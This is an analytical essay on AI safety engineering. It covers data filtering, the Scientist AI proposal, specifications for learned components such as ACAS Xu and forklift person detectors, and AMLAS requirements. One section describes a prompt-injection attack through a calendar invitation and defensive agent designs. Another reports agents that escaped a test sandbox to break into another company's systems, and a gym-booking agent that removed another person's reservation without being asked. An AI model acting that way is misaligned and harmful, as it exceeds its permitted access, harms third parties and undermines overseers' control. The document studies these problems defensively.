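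Filtering is also less durable when the removed data are easy to obtain. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found that filtering worked moderately well in specialised scientific models, but that fine-tuning on the removed data restored the lost performance with modest resources.

### Whether ignorance removes the hazard

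How much protection filtering provides depends on who controls the weights. Anyone with suitable data and some skill can restore the filtered knowledge to an open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues call 10,000 steps "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning, since a person who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, and note that the set of documents and questions they used cost its makers over $200,000. Filtering an open-weight model is therefore a real obstacle to a casual user, but a much smaller one to a well-funded group.

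A company that keeps its weights private can decide who fine-tunes the model, and it can also store sensitive knowledge outside the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could put this material in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users, such as researchers with a legitimate need. The hazard would then be in the database, like a chemical kept in a locked store away from the main plant. Access restrictions are a safeguard and can fail, but the company would know where the material was.

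These distinctions matter for safety cases, the structured arguments that developers use to justify calling a system acceptably safe. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, rely too much on testing a finished model and finding no problem. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and that tests are only part of the evidence.

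They call eliminating hazards the first line of defence but doubt that it is always possible for frontier AI. In their example, a model's knowledge about weapons "cannot be completely designed out" because the training data are so large. The developer then trains the model with human feedback, trains it further in how to handle harmful requests, and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

Feakins and colleagues are probably right that no filter will catch everything, but the size of the data is a poor reason to go straight to refusal training. Searching more data takes more compute, but so does training on it, and in Deep Ignorance the search took less than 1% of the total compute. A developer who followed the order of measures in machine safety would first record what the filter removed, estimate how much it missed, and test how easily someone could restore the removed capability.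 Refusal training would then deal with what was left. Feakins and colleagues do mention elsewhere that a safety case might include changes to training data.

### Agents that cannot act on what they read

An agent can do harm without any dangerous knowledge. Suppose an assistant can read a user's email and calendar and send messages. A stranger sends a calendar invitation with hidden instructions to forward private messages. The language model receives both the user's request and the invitation as text, and may follow the stranger's instructions. This is called prompt injection. Developers can train models to ignore such instructions, or add detectors, but neither is guaranteed to stop every attack.

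*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the model can be fooled. Its principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. The paper describes six ways to design an agent so that it follows this principle, at least in part, and two of them suit the email assistant.

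The first is called plan-then-execute. The user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. Before opening the calendar, the assistant commits to a plan to read today's entries and then send an email to the boss's address. Ordinary software allows only those two actions. A hidden instruction in the calendar can't add a recipient or delete a message, because neither action is in the plan, but it can still change what the email says.

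The assistant can no longer change its plan in response to what it finds. If the calendar shows that the boss is on leave and a deputy is standing in, it can't decide to write to the deputy instead. Some requests also need a plan that leaves details open. To tell the user's regular collaborators about her holiday, the assistant has to work out who they are from old messages, so untrusted text can influence who receives the email.

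The other arrangement, called the dual LLM pattern, divides the work between two language models. One has tools but never reads untrusted text. The other reads untrusted text but has no tools. The same request would go as follows:

1. The model with tools asks ordinary software to fetch today's calendar and store it under a label, without showing it the contents.
2. It asks the model without tools to turn the stored calendar into a short email, which the software stores under a second label.
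3. It tells the software to send whatever is under the second label to the boss.

The model in charge never sees untrusted text, so it can safely plan again later in the conversation. But it also can't detect that the draft is nonsense, or that the calendar is empty and there is nothing to send. A hidden instruction can still corrupt the draft, and if the model without tools also had access to confidential messages, the draft might reveal them.

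Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that neither pattern would make an email assistant less useful for most tasks, because the user's request, not incoming mail, should determine what the assistant does. That seems right for sending a schedule, but it is wrong for a request such as "deal with whatever came in overnight", which many busy people would like to make. The assistant can only carry out that request if the text of an email can determine what it does, which the principle forbids.

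Both patterns remove one hazard, an unplanned action set off by a stranger's text, if the software that enforces them works. A misleading email is still a hazard. A developer could let the assistant write drafts but not send anything. The user would then have to notice a bad draft before sending it, which is fairly easy on a large screen but much harder when she is listening to a voice assistant in a car. All these limits are easy to reverse, because a product team that wants a more helpful assistant can restore the missing permission.

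### Access that designers overlook

Designers can also be wrong about what an agent can do. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, review several incidents from that year. In one, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks in an environment meant to be isolated. The agents could install software through a package service with limited internet access. They exploited a flaw in the service, reached the open internet and broke into another company's systems.

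In a more ordinary case, an Australian asked his agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The gym's booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent tested this weakness by removing the first person on the list, which moved its user up to third. The user had not asked for this and told the agent to undo it, but the agent couldn't restore the other person's place.

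In both cases, the agent could do more than its designers or user intended because a connected system allowed more than it should have. Counting an agent's tools is therefore not enough to show that it cannot do harm. OpenAI could have copied the necessary packages into the test environment beforehand and left out the network connection, so that the agent could not have exploited a flaw in the package service. The gym customer's agent would have been harmless if it could only read the waiting list and tell him when a place became free, although it would then have been little more useful than a notification.

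### A predictor without goals

An AI system that pursues goals may deceive people or resist being switched off because doing so helps it reach those goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and estimates probabilities but does not try to change anything. They suggested using it to help human scientists, check the actions of other AI agents, and help researchers build more capable AI safely.

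*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how training might produce such a system, the Scientist AI. Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, so they may imitate human drives. The Scientist AI would instead treat most text as evidence about its author. If a company writes that its product is safe, the training data record that the company made the claim, and the predictor estimates separately whether the product is safe. Training also never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. A weather model trained this way could forecast a flood, but it would not be rewarded for causing one.

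They also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

All possible predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

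The inequality follows almost directly from these definitions, so the case for safety depends on R and C being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be limited because nothing in training directly favours predictors that do this. Both arguments are plausible, but neither number has been measured. The proof also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of any agent built around the predictor. One essential step, converting ordinary text into records of who claimed what, so far exists only as a list of requirements.

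The main practical objection is that customers want agents, and a system that only predicts can't book a flight or repair software. The podcaster Rob Wiblin put this to Bengio in an interview for 80,000 Hours in April 2026. Bengio replied that companies could first use the predictor as a guardrail, which would estimate the harm from each action an existing agent proposes and block the dangerous ones. Later, developers could build an agent out of the predictor by using it to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal safely, and then choosing among them. He believes similar mathematics can guarantee the safety of such an agent.

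The predictor would be a safeguard if used as a guardrail, since the agent it watches would still have its goals. The later design puts goals back, but in program code outside the predictor that people can read and check, which is better than having unknown goals inside a neural network. But the proof published after the interview doesn't cover such an agent, so the guarantee doesn't yet extend to the system that customers want. Bengio also accepts that someone could remove the guardrail or tell the system to look after itself.

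*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that even honest answers could be dangerous. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe steps that include building an agent to do it. The post also argues that good science requires actively seeking information. A human would still have to carry out the steps, and a guardrail could withhold the answer if it predicted harm. But people who routinely followed the system's plans would supply the agency that its designers left out.

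### Limits on general-purpose systems

Deep Ignorance shows that a model can lack knowledge of a narrow subject and remain useful for nearly everything else. The model is less useful to people who need that subject, such as vaccine researchers, and the loss grows as the subject widens. A model with no knowledge of medicine would be much less valuable to the public than one that lacks a few specialised areas of biology.

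Limiting a general-purpose agent is harder than filtering a model. A filtered model can still discuss thousands of other subjects, but an agent that must not act on untrusted text loses part of almost every open-ended task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this loss because they think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. They designed their patterns to stop an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks.

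A company can still use one general-purpose model to run many limited agents. One might read invoices and return only the amounts, while another pays approved suppliers and never opens an email. Each would have a small, known set of permissions that a developer could check. The company would have to prevent the agents from passing instructions to each other, for example by having software reject any message between them that isn't a number. An invoice with hidden instructions could then make the first agent report the wrong amount, but it couldn't add a supplier.

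## Whether a learned function can be specified

A developer can easily write a rule that an invoice-reading agent must send only numbers to the agent that pays suppliers, and can check that the rule is enforced by reading the code. Requiring the agent to read the right amount from every invoice is much harder, because nobody can write a rule that finds the amount in every possible layout. Companies usually choose a language model for the job for this reason. Some engineers conclude from such cases that learned components have no specification and that nobody can assure their safety by the usual methods.

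### Specifications, objectives, data and tests

An aviation guideline defines a specification as a collection of requirements that together set the criteria for a system's functions and attributes. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, starts from this definition and adds that a specification should help to show whether the developers understood what they were supposed to build.

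Machine learning teams often use other things in its place. The table shows how these differ for the forklift's person detector, with invented figures.

| | Forklift example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wish | The forklift should see people reliably | Which people, how far away and how reliably |
| Training objective | Make the average loss on the training images as small as possible | How small is small enough, and which mistakes injure people |
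| Dataset | 10,000 labelled images | The right answer for every other image |
| Test set | 2,000 more labelled images | How many mistakes are acceptable |
| Specification | Report every person within 10 m, standing or crouching, in light above 50 lux, within 0.2 seconds, with at most one miss in 10,000 | How the detector does it |

Developers need most of these, but they can lose something each time they translate one into another. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) notes that engineers can state the requirement for an object detector fairly simply, as a maximum error rate. For a controller that learns by trial and error, they have to turn the safety requirement into rewards, which is harder. Even simple requirements can change in translation. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming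 Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found mismatches between the property a team trains a network to have and the property it later tries to prove. A low training loss is therefore poor evidence that a network meets its specification.

### The argument that learned functions have no specification

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

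1. Developers use machine learning where nobody can write the rule.
2. Safety assurance needs a written rule to check the component against.
3. Developers therefore cannot assure learned components in the usual way.

Bensalem and colleagues think engineers can make ordinary software extremely reliable because they have a specification for it. They consider this unlikely for machine learning models, partly because these models have no specification. In *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) also consider a formal design specification generally infeasible for a learned model. They cite a review of car safety standards that found that about 40% of the methods for software safety do not apply to machine learning.

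"Rule" means a procedure for producing an answer in the first premise, but a criterion for judging one in the second. People can have a criterion without a procedure. For example, finding the prime factors of a very large number can take an impractical amount of computing, but a proposed answer is easy to check by multiplying. The first premise could therefore be true of a task that still has a good specification.

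### A network with a complete rule

The first premise is false for one of the most studied networks in safety research. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes seven inputs, including the distance and angle to the other aircraft and both speeds, and gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers calculated the expected cost of each advisory in advance for a grid of possible encounters and stored the results in a table. In flight, the system looks up the nearest encounter and selects the advisory with the lowest cost.

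The engineers already had the rule as a table, but it took up more than two gigabytes, and they worried that certified aircraft hardware could not hold it. They trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, which together took up less than three megabytes.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tested whether these networks satisfied ten written properties. One of them covers encounters in which the other aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer, where the output must never be "clear of conflict". Properties like this have the form

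for every input x: if P(x), then Q(f(x))

Here P describes the encounter, f is the network and Q is the condition on its output. The Reluplex program searches for an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. If a complete search finds none, the property holds for every input that P covers, including those between the points of the original table.

Each network contains 300 units that either pass a number on or replace it with zero. A complete search is possible because once the program fixes which of the two every unit does, the network reduces to linear equations that standard methods can solve. There are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try, so Reluplex puts off these choices for as long as it can. Katz and colleagues often found that fixing about a tenth of the units settled the rest.

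Six of the ten properties held on every network tested. Another held on 41 of 45 networks, and the program timed out on the other four. It also timed out on the only network tested for a further property. One search found an input for which a network contradicted the table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

The remaining property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated option when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. It failed on 35 networks. The developers reviewed the failures and judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks were biased towards repeating their previous advisory. Their written requirement had been stricter than what they wanted.

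### When the table and the properties disagree

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports how often five of the 45 networks gave the same advisory as the table. When the table's advisory was "clear of conflict", the networks matched it in 92% to 99% of encounters. When the advisory was a turn, they matched it in only 57% to 70%. Some of the mismatches may be mild, such as a weak left turn in place of a strong one. Still, a team that looked only at average accuracy would miss most of the problem, because encounters that need no action make up a large part of the table.

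Boniol and colleagues then checked the ten properties against the table, which has five parts, one for each previous advisory. Four of the properties failed on at least one part. For example, one property requires a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, and two parts of the table break it. Katz and colleagues had proved this property, but only for one network, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Still, a designer cannot build a network that both copies the table perfectly and always satisfies the property.

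Boniol and colleagues ask whether the table or the properties should count as the truth about the system, and leave the question open. It seems best to treat neither as final. The table is the best solution to a mathematical problem, but engineers chose the costs and flight model and may have chosen badly. The properties record what experts expect a sensible system to do, and the experts may have overlooked an unusual encounter. When the two conflict, the experts can examine the exact combination of distance, angle and speed where they disagree and decide whether to correct the table or the property.

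The same study weakens the case for using a network here at all. Boniol and colleagues compressed the table by merging its repeated patterns, which shrank each part from 944 megabytes to less than three without changing any advisory. The compressed version handles only one other aircraft at a time, because it leaves out the costs that the system needs to weigh several at once. In that case, engineers can have the exact rule in about 12 megabytes. ACAS Xu refutes the first premise as a general claim, but it is little guide to harder tasks where no such table exists, which is where developers have the most reason to use machine learning.

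### "Detect every pedestrian"

The properties of ACAS Xu are easy to write because its inputs have a physical meaning. An engineer can define "close" as a distance below some number of metres. The input to a pedestrian detector is a grid of perhaps a million pixels, and nobody can write the condition P, "there is a pedestrian in this image", in terms of pixel values. The National Academies give the same example with a car instead of a pedestrian.

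Defining the concept in words doesn't fully solve the problem either. Delseny and colleagues start with a dictionary definition of a pedestrian as a person going on foot. This leaves out people in wheelchairs, so they try "person" instead, but the dictionary defines that in terms of "human", which is no clearer. They point out that any definition outside mathematics replaces one undefined term with another, but that this matters more in machine learning because the gap between the concept and the available data is so wide.

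Engineers can still write some exact requirements for an image network. One is robustness, which Cordeiro and colleagues express roughly as follows for a known image a:

for every image x: if ‖x − a‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(a)‖ ≤ δ

In words, if an image differs from a by no more than a small amount ε, the output may change by no more than δ. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that somebody has to write this property down, because it covers images that are not in the dataset and a network therefore cannot learn it from data alone. They take this as evidence against a strict division between tasks that people program and tasks that machines learn from examples.

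Robustness leaves most of the task unspecified, however. A detector that labels every image "empty floor" is perfectly robust. The property also applies only near images the engineers already have. Ideally they would require correct behaviour on every realistic image, but as Cordeiro and colleagues explain, realistic inputs usually have no precise mathematical definition.

The first premise is true for pedestrian detection, since nobody can write the procedure, but people can judge the results. Two inspectors standing in a warehouse would agree almost every time on whether a person was within 10 m of the forklift, and they could decide in advance how to treat unusual cases, such as a worker sitting in a parked vehicle. Their criterion works for one scene at a time, but they cannot use it to prove anything about all possible images.

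### Partial specifications

The second premise is that safety assurance must have a complete written rule. Safety researchers such as Krzysztof Czarnecki and Rick Salay have instead proposed partial specifications, in which engineers write down the requirements they can state and accept that these don't define the whole function. For the forklift, they could require that a detected person never jump five metres between two frames or be four metres tall. A program can check such conditions without a definition of a person. These checks catch some absurd outputs, but a detector that never reports anybody would pass them all.

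Engineers can also limit the size of the errors. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) treats perception as a kind of measurement and proposes stating its safety requirements in terms of uncertainty, as is done for measuring instruments. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a related idea called a perception contract, which bounds how far a learned component's estimates may be from the truth. Its examples include estimates of a car's position in its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead, which can become less accurate in rain and fog. The method uses the contract to correct the estimates, so that a controller that is safe with perfect perception stays safe with imperfect perception.

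This approach suits quantities such as distance, because a controller can allow for a bounded error, as in the earlier braking example. But if the forklift's detector doesn't report a person at all, there is no estimate to correct. Engineers also need evidence that the contract's bound holds, which they have to get from data.

### Splitting the function

Mohseni and colleagues suggest breaking a learned component into smaller ones with simpler tasks. Suppose one part of the forklift's software uses a laser scanner to find anything that rises more than 20 cm above the floor, and another decides whether the object is a person. Engineers can specify the first part completely because height above a floor is a geometric property, and they may not need machine learning to build it.

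The second part still has to recognise people, so splitting moves the difficulty into a smaller component but doesn't remove it. Errors can also add up across the parts. If each part misses one person in 1,000 and the misses don't overlap, the system misses about two in 1,000. Splitting helps most when the designers can then drop the unspecified part. For example, a forklift that stops for every object above 20 cm doesn't have to recognise people, although it will also stop for empty boxes.

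### Data as the specification

A third reply is that nobody can write the rule, so the data should serve as the specification. Bensalem and colleagues quote the slogan "data is the new specification", and the National Academies adopt a version of it. They describe a learned component as specified by a set of training examples, rather than by a written functional specification as a conventional component is. They conclude that designers should state how much training data each component needs and along which dimensions the data must vary. For a system that detects other vehicles, these dimensions might include height, width, colour and speed. The testing team should draw up its own data requirements separately, and if several teams independently reach similar requirements, that is a good sign that the requirements are valid.

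The National Academies accept that a specification of this kind will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible input. Suppose the forklift's designers choose five dimensions (pose, clothing, lighting, distance and how much of the person is hidden) with five levels each. That makes 3,125 combinations, so 10,000 images spread evenly would supply only about three for each. For inputs between these examples, safety depends on the network behaving smoothly, so that an input halfway between two known cases gets an answer between theirs. Some learning methods don't reliably behave this way.

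A specification should show when something is wrong, but if a dataset is the only specification, there is no standard for finding errors in the dataset itself. If an annotator forgets to mark a crouching person, a detector that misses the person still meets the specification. If everybody in the images wears an orange vest, a detector of people and a detector of orange fit the data equally well. Delseny and colleagues partly avoid this problem by treating the dataset as one part of the specification, alongside the written requirements, and asking that it be correct, complete and consistent. These criteria only make sense if the engineers have some idea of the right answers apart from the data.

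The National Academies' proposal is better than the slogan for the same reason. It requires a written list of amounts and dimensions, which a dataset can fail to meet. For example, an inspector can count the images of crouching people in dim light and find too few. But the list sets requirements for the data, not the detector's behaviour, so the designers still need a maximum error rate for each scenario. The list may also omit a dimension that matters, and the National Academies acknowledge that nobody can check before deployment whether the data vary in all the important ways.

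Together, these replies weaken the second premise. Assurance needs a way to tell acceptable results from unacceptable ones, and engineers can often do this with error limits for each scenario, a few exact properties and people's judgement of individual cases. They do lose proof, since most of the evidence for a component such as a pedestrian detector will be statistical, which departs from the usual way of assuring software. The conclusion is correct in that narrower sense, but it doesn't follow that a learned component has no specification or that nobody can assure it.

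### Models that pass the same test

Testing alone may not fully specify a learned function. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. The earlier discussion of readable models relied on the fact that a dataset usually has many good models. Here that fact is a hazard, because the models may behave differently once conditions change, and developers cannot use the test to choose between them.

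D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a network that was then standard for classifying images. The copies differed only in the random numbers used during training. The researchers tested them on ordinary images and on altered versions of the same images.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Much brighter | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
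| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Blurred by motion | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary images. Their scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images, so one fairly typical copy might get 17% right and another 22%. A copy's score on the ordinary test barely predicted its scores on the altered ones. A developer who trained and shipped one network would have left its behaviour on pixelated images to chance.

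A medical example in the same paper is closer to a safety problem. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies performed similarly on the standard test but varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. Clinics use different cameras, so a clinic could receive a better or worse copy without anybody knowing.

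In the pneumonia project, by contrast, learning the dangerous asthma pattern improved accuracy on the data, so every well-trained model was likely to learn it. In an underspecified task, some copies behave better than others even though they fit the data equally well. That makes the fault easier to correct, at least in principle. If the specification includes a minimum accuracy for each camera type, the developers can test all ten copies and keep one that passes. D'Amour and colleagues thought that developers could often add such requirements without losing accuracy on the ordinary test.

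Although these networks are old, the advice is still current. In 2025 the National Academies recommended that developers set accuracy targets for each scenario and check whether a component relies on accidental patterns, for instance by changing an image's background to see if the answer changes. Like any written requirement, these tests cover only conditions that someone has anticipated, such as a new camera.

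### Behaviour documents for language models

A general-purpose language model may have to write a poem, repair a program and discuss a medical diagnosis. Nobody can write a functional specification for all of this, or list the scenarios in which to measure errors. Some developers instead publish a document that describes in ordinary language how the model should behave.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior", though "formal" here means official, not mathematical. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's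 *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update retires much of the detailed guidance on style but keeps a chain of command for conflicting instructions. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both.

By the standard of the forklift table, much of this is closer to a wish than a specification. An inspector can check whether a model crossed a firm boundary, but people may disagree about whether an answer showed care. OpenAI also acknowledges that its current models do not fully reflect the new text, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. The document is therefore not a reliable description of what the models do, though this is not a fault, since a specification may well come before the thing it describes.

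Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for contradictions and gaps in an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec. They used language models to write more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two reasonable values, such as doing as the user asks and giving sound business advice. They put the requests to twelve models, including five from OpenAI. Three of the twelve, including one from OpenAI, then judged whether the OpenAI models' answers complied with the Model Spec.

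In a random sample of these requests, a majority of the judges found fault with all five OpenAI models' answers 1.1% of the time. For requests on which the models disagreed strongly, the figure was 5.1%. Zhang and colleagues argue that when very different answers all fail, the document is probably the cause. In one case, a user asked for information that could be dangerous but also had legitimate research uses. Answering risked breaking the safety rules, while refusing broke the principle of assuming good intentions.

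The judges often disagreed too. Any two of them reached the same verdict on 68% to 77% of the answers. Agreement among all three was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, the document could support either verdict on a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change, as the user had requested. One judge accepted the course because everything in it was true, and another rejected it because the omissions were misleading.

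These percentages don't show how often the problem arises in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to be difficult. The judges were language models, which can misread even a clear rule, but the researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to interpretation. The study is good evidence that the document did not settle many hard cases. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict or are too vague, the outcome depends on the people who rate a model's answers and on the training method, so part of the real specification is never written down.

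The October version may have fixed some of the contradictions, but relying more on values and judgement is unlikely to make verdicts more uniform. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version much like the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what a model should do in a difficult case. Lawyers face the same trade-off between detailed rules, which are easier to check but fail in situations their writers didn't foresee, and general principles, which cover those situations but lead to more argument about what they require.

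Outsiders can at least test the clear parts of a specification. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) treats developers' published safety claims (for example, that a model refuses harmful requests) as specifications. Its method turns each claim into test prompts and varies their wording. A bad answer counts as a failure only if the varied prompt still tests the original claim. The method can't test claims about the training procedure or internal safeguards that outsiders cannot observe.

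A company that uses a language model for one job can write a much more precise specification than the model's maker can. If the model reads invoices, the company could require that the amount it extracts match the printed total on at least 999 of every 1,000 invoices from approved suppliers, and that illegible scans go to a clerk. The clerk can check any answer by looking at the invoice, even though nobody can write the rule for finding the total.

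## From a hazard to a measurable requirement

The invoice company can write its requirement directly, because a wrong amount is the harm it wants to avoid. A forklift maker wants to avoid crushed feet, but its person detector only draws rectangles on images. To specify the detector, engineers have to work out which mistakes in the rectangles could lead to an injury, and how many are tolerable.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for this from safety engineers at the University of York. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Developers write part of a safety case at each stage and return to earlier stages if they find a problem later. The first three stages take them from the hazard to a list of the data they need.

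### From the vehicle to the detector

AMLAS begins with the hazard analysis of the whole system. The forklift's detector contributes to the hazard when it fails to report somebody in the vehicle's path. Engineers then write a requirement for the detector that applies whatever technology it uses. In an example for a car, Hawkins and colleagues require the detector to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, and to locate them correctly, when the car is 50 metres from the crossing.

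Engineers can calculate such a distance from speeds and braking. Suppose the forklift travels at 2 m/s, takes half a second to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². It covers one metre before braking and another while braking, and stops after 1.5 seconds. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 2.4 metres in that time, so the detector has to report the person before the gap shrinks to 4.4 metres. If a wet floor halves the braking rate, that distance rises to 7 metres.

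The engineers also decide how much of the job to give the detector. Hawkins and colleagues note that a component without machine learning, such as a contact bumper, can reduce the burden on the learned one. A human supervisor can too, but the engineers have to allow for people's tendency to trust automation too much.

### Errors per hour, per encounter and per frame

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe how to turn a tolerable rate of failure into a requirement for a detector of stop signs:

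1. Decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are tolerable, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver.
2. Use the number of signs that the vehicle will meet in 1,000 miles to find the tolerable probability of missing any one sign.
3. Work out in how many camera frames the detector must find each sign for the vehicle to respond safely.
4. Use the vehicle's top speed and worst braking to set the distance.

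Their resulting requirement is that the detector find the sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.

The third step can go wrong. Suppose a vehicle passes 1,000 stop signs and films each one in 20 frames, and its detector finds the sign in 95% of the frames. If the detector misses each sign in only one frame, the vehicle can still stop every time. If it misses 50 signs in all 20 frames, the vehicle drives past those 50 signs.

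The same problem arises with the forklift. Suppose it encounters 10 people an hour, and its makers will tolerate 10⁻⁶ dangerous misses an hour, which is one in a million hours. The limit for each encounter is then

10⁻⁶ / 10 = 10⁻⁷

A person steps out from behind a rack 7.5 metres ahead. The forklift and the person approach each other at 3.6 m/s, so the gap shrinks to 4.4 metres in about 0.86 seconds. With five frames a second, the detector has four chances to report the person in time. If it misses 1% of frames, and each miss is independent of the others, the probability that it misses all four is

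0.01⁴ = 10⁻⁸

This is ten times better than the limit. But suppose there is one person in 10,000 whom the detector misses in every frame, perhaps because their padded suit is the same grey as the racks. The probability of a dangerous miss is then about 10⁻⁴ per encounter, 1,000 times the limit. More frames would not help, because the detector would miss this person in those too. The problem would barely show in a test that counts frames, because it raises the share of missed frames only from 1% to 1.01%.

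The sample specification given earlier for this detector allowed one miss in 10,000, but it was unclear whether that meant frames or people. If it meant people, it was 1,000 times too loose for this forklift. If it meant frames, it did not rule out all the misses involving the same person.

Even a limit per encounter can leave some people in danger if engineers average it over everybody. Suppose cold-store workers account for one encounter in 10,000, and the detector misses them in one of every 1,000 of those encounters but never misses anybody else. The average miss rate is 10⁻⁷, so the detector passes, while the cold-store workers face 10,000 times the intended risk at each encounter. Engineers therefore need to apply the limit separately to each group of people or conditions that could make detection harder, such as people who are crouching, carrying boxes or using wheelchairs. An ordinary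 test set is far too small to confirm a rate of 10⁻⁷, but engineers at least know from the calculation what they have to show.

A bumper could make the detector's requirement less strict. If the bumper safely stops the forklift in 99 of every 100 encounters that the detector misses, the detector's allowed miss rate rises to 10⁻⁵ per encounter. A detector that always misses one person in 10,000 would still exceed this limit tenfold.

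### Nine frames in a row

Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at the German institute Fraunhofer IKS did a similar calculation for a real detector in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*. The detector used three ceiling cameras to watch the space around a fixed robot arm, which has to stop when a person comes near. The top-level requirement was that a forceful collision between the arm and a person be improbable. From this they derived a limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour for the detector.

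On 2,520 test images, the detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 marked people, or about 25%. The researchers had included many difficult images, so the rate in ordinary use might be lower. They calculated that the probability of missing a person in nine consecutive frames was about 4 × 10⁻⁶. Since this is below 10⁻⁵, they concluded that combining nine frames would satisfy the requirement, provided the frames were statistically independent.

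Their own examples of difficult cases make it unlikely that misses are independent from frame to frame. One shows a person bending down to tie a shoe, and another shows a person mostly hidden by a box. Both are likely to look much the same in the next frame. The units don't match either, because 4 × 10⁻⁶ is a probability for one run of nine frames and 10⁻⁵ is a rate per hour. At ten encounters an hour, even independent misses would produce 4 × 10⁻⁵ failures an hour, four times the limit. The system would need eleven frames to meet the limit.

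Kurzidem and colleagues present the result as one round in a longer process and don't claim that the detector is ready for use. They added a conventional motion detector as a fallback for unusual poses. It should help detect a crouching worker who moves but may miss one who keeps still.

### Requirements on the model's output

Once engineers know what the detector must achieve, they have to express it in terms of the model's outputs. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people intend and what they write down a "semantic gap". The gap is wide here because drivers and doctors have always relied on judgement that nobody had to put into words.

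Two examples from Hawkins and colleagues show how easily a model can meet a requirement without achieving its purpose. One requires that every box the model draws be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the pedestrian. A model that draws no boxes satisfies this. Another requires the model to identify the presence of any person with an accuracy of at least 0.93. If 5% of frames contain a person, a model that never reports anybody has an accuracy of 0.95. Hawkins and colleagues offer these as illustrations and warn against relying on a single measure, but a team that copied either requirement on its own could approve a useless detector.

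AMLAS calls for at least two kinds of requirement. Performance requirements limit the model's errors, and robustness requirements list the changes in conditions, such as lighting or a person's pose, under which those limits must still hold.

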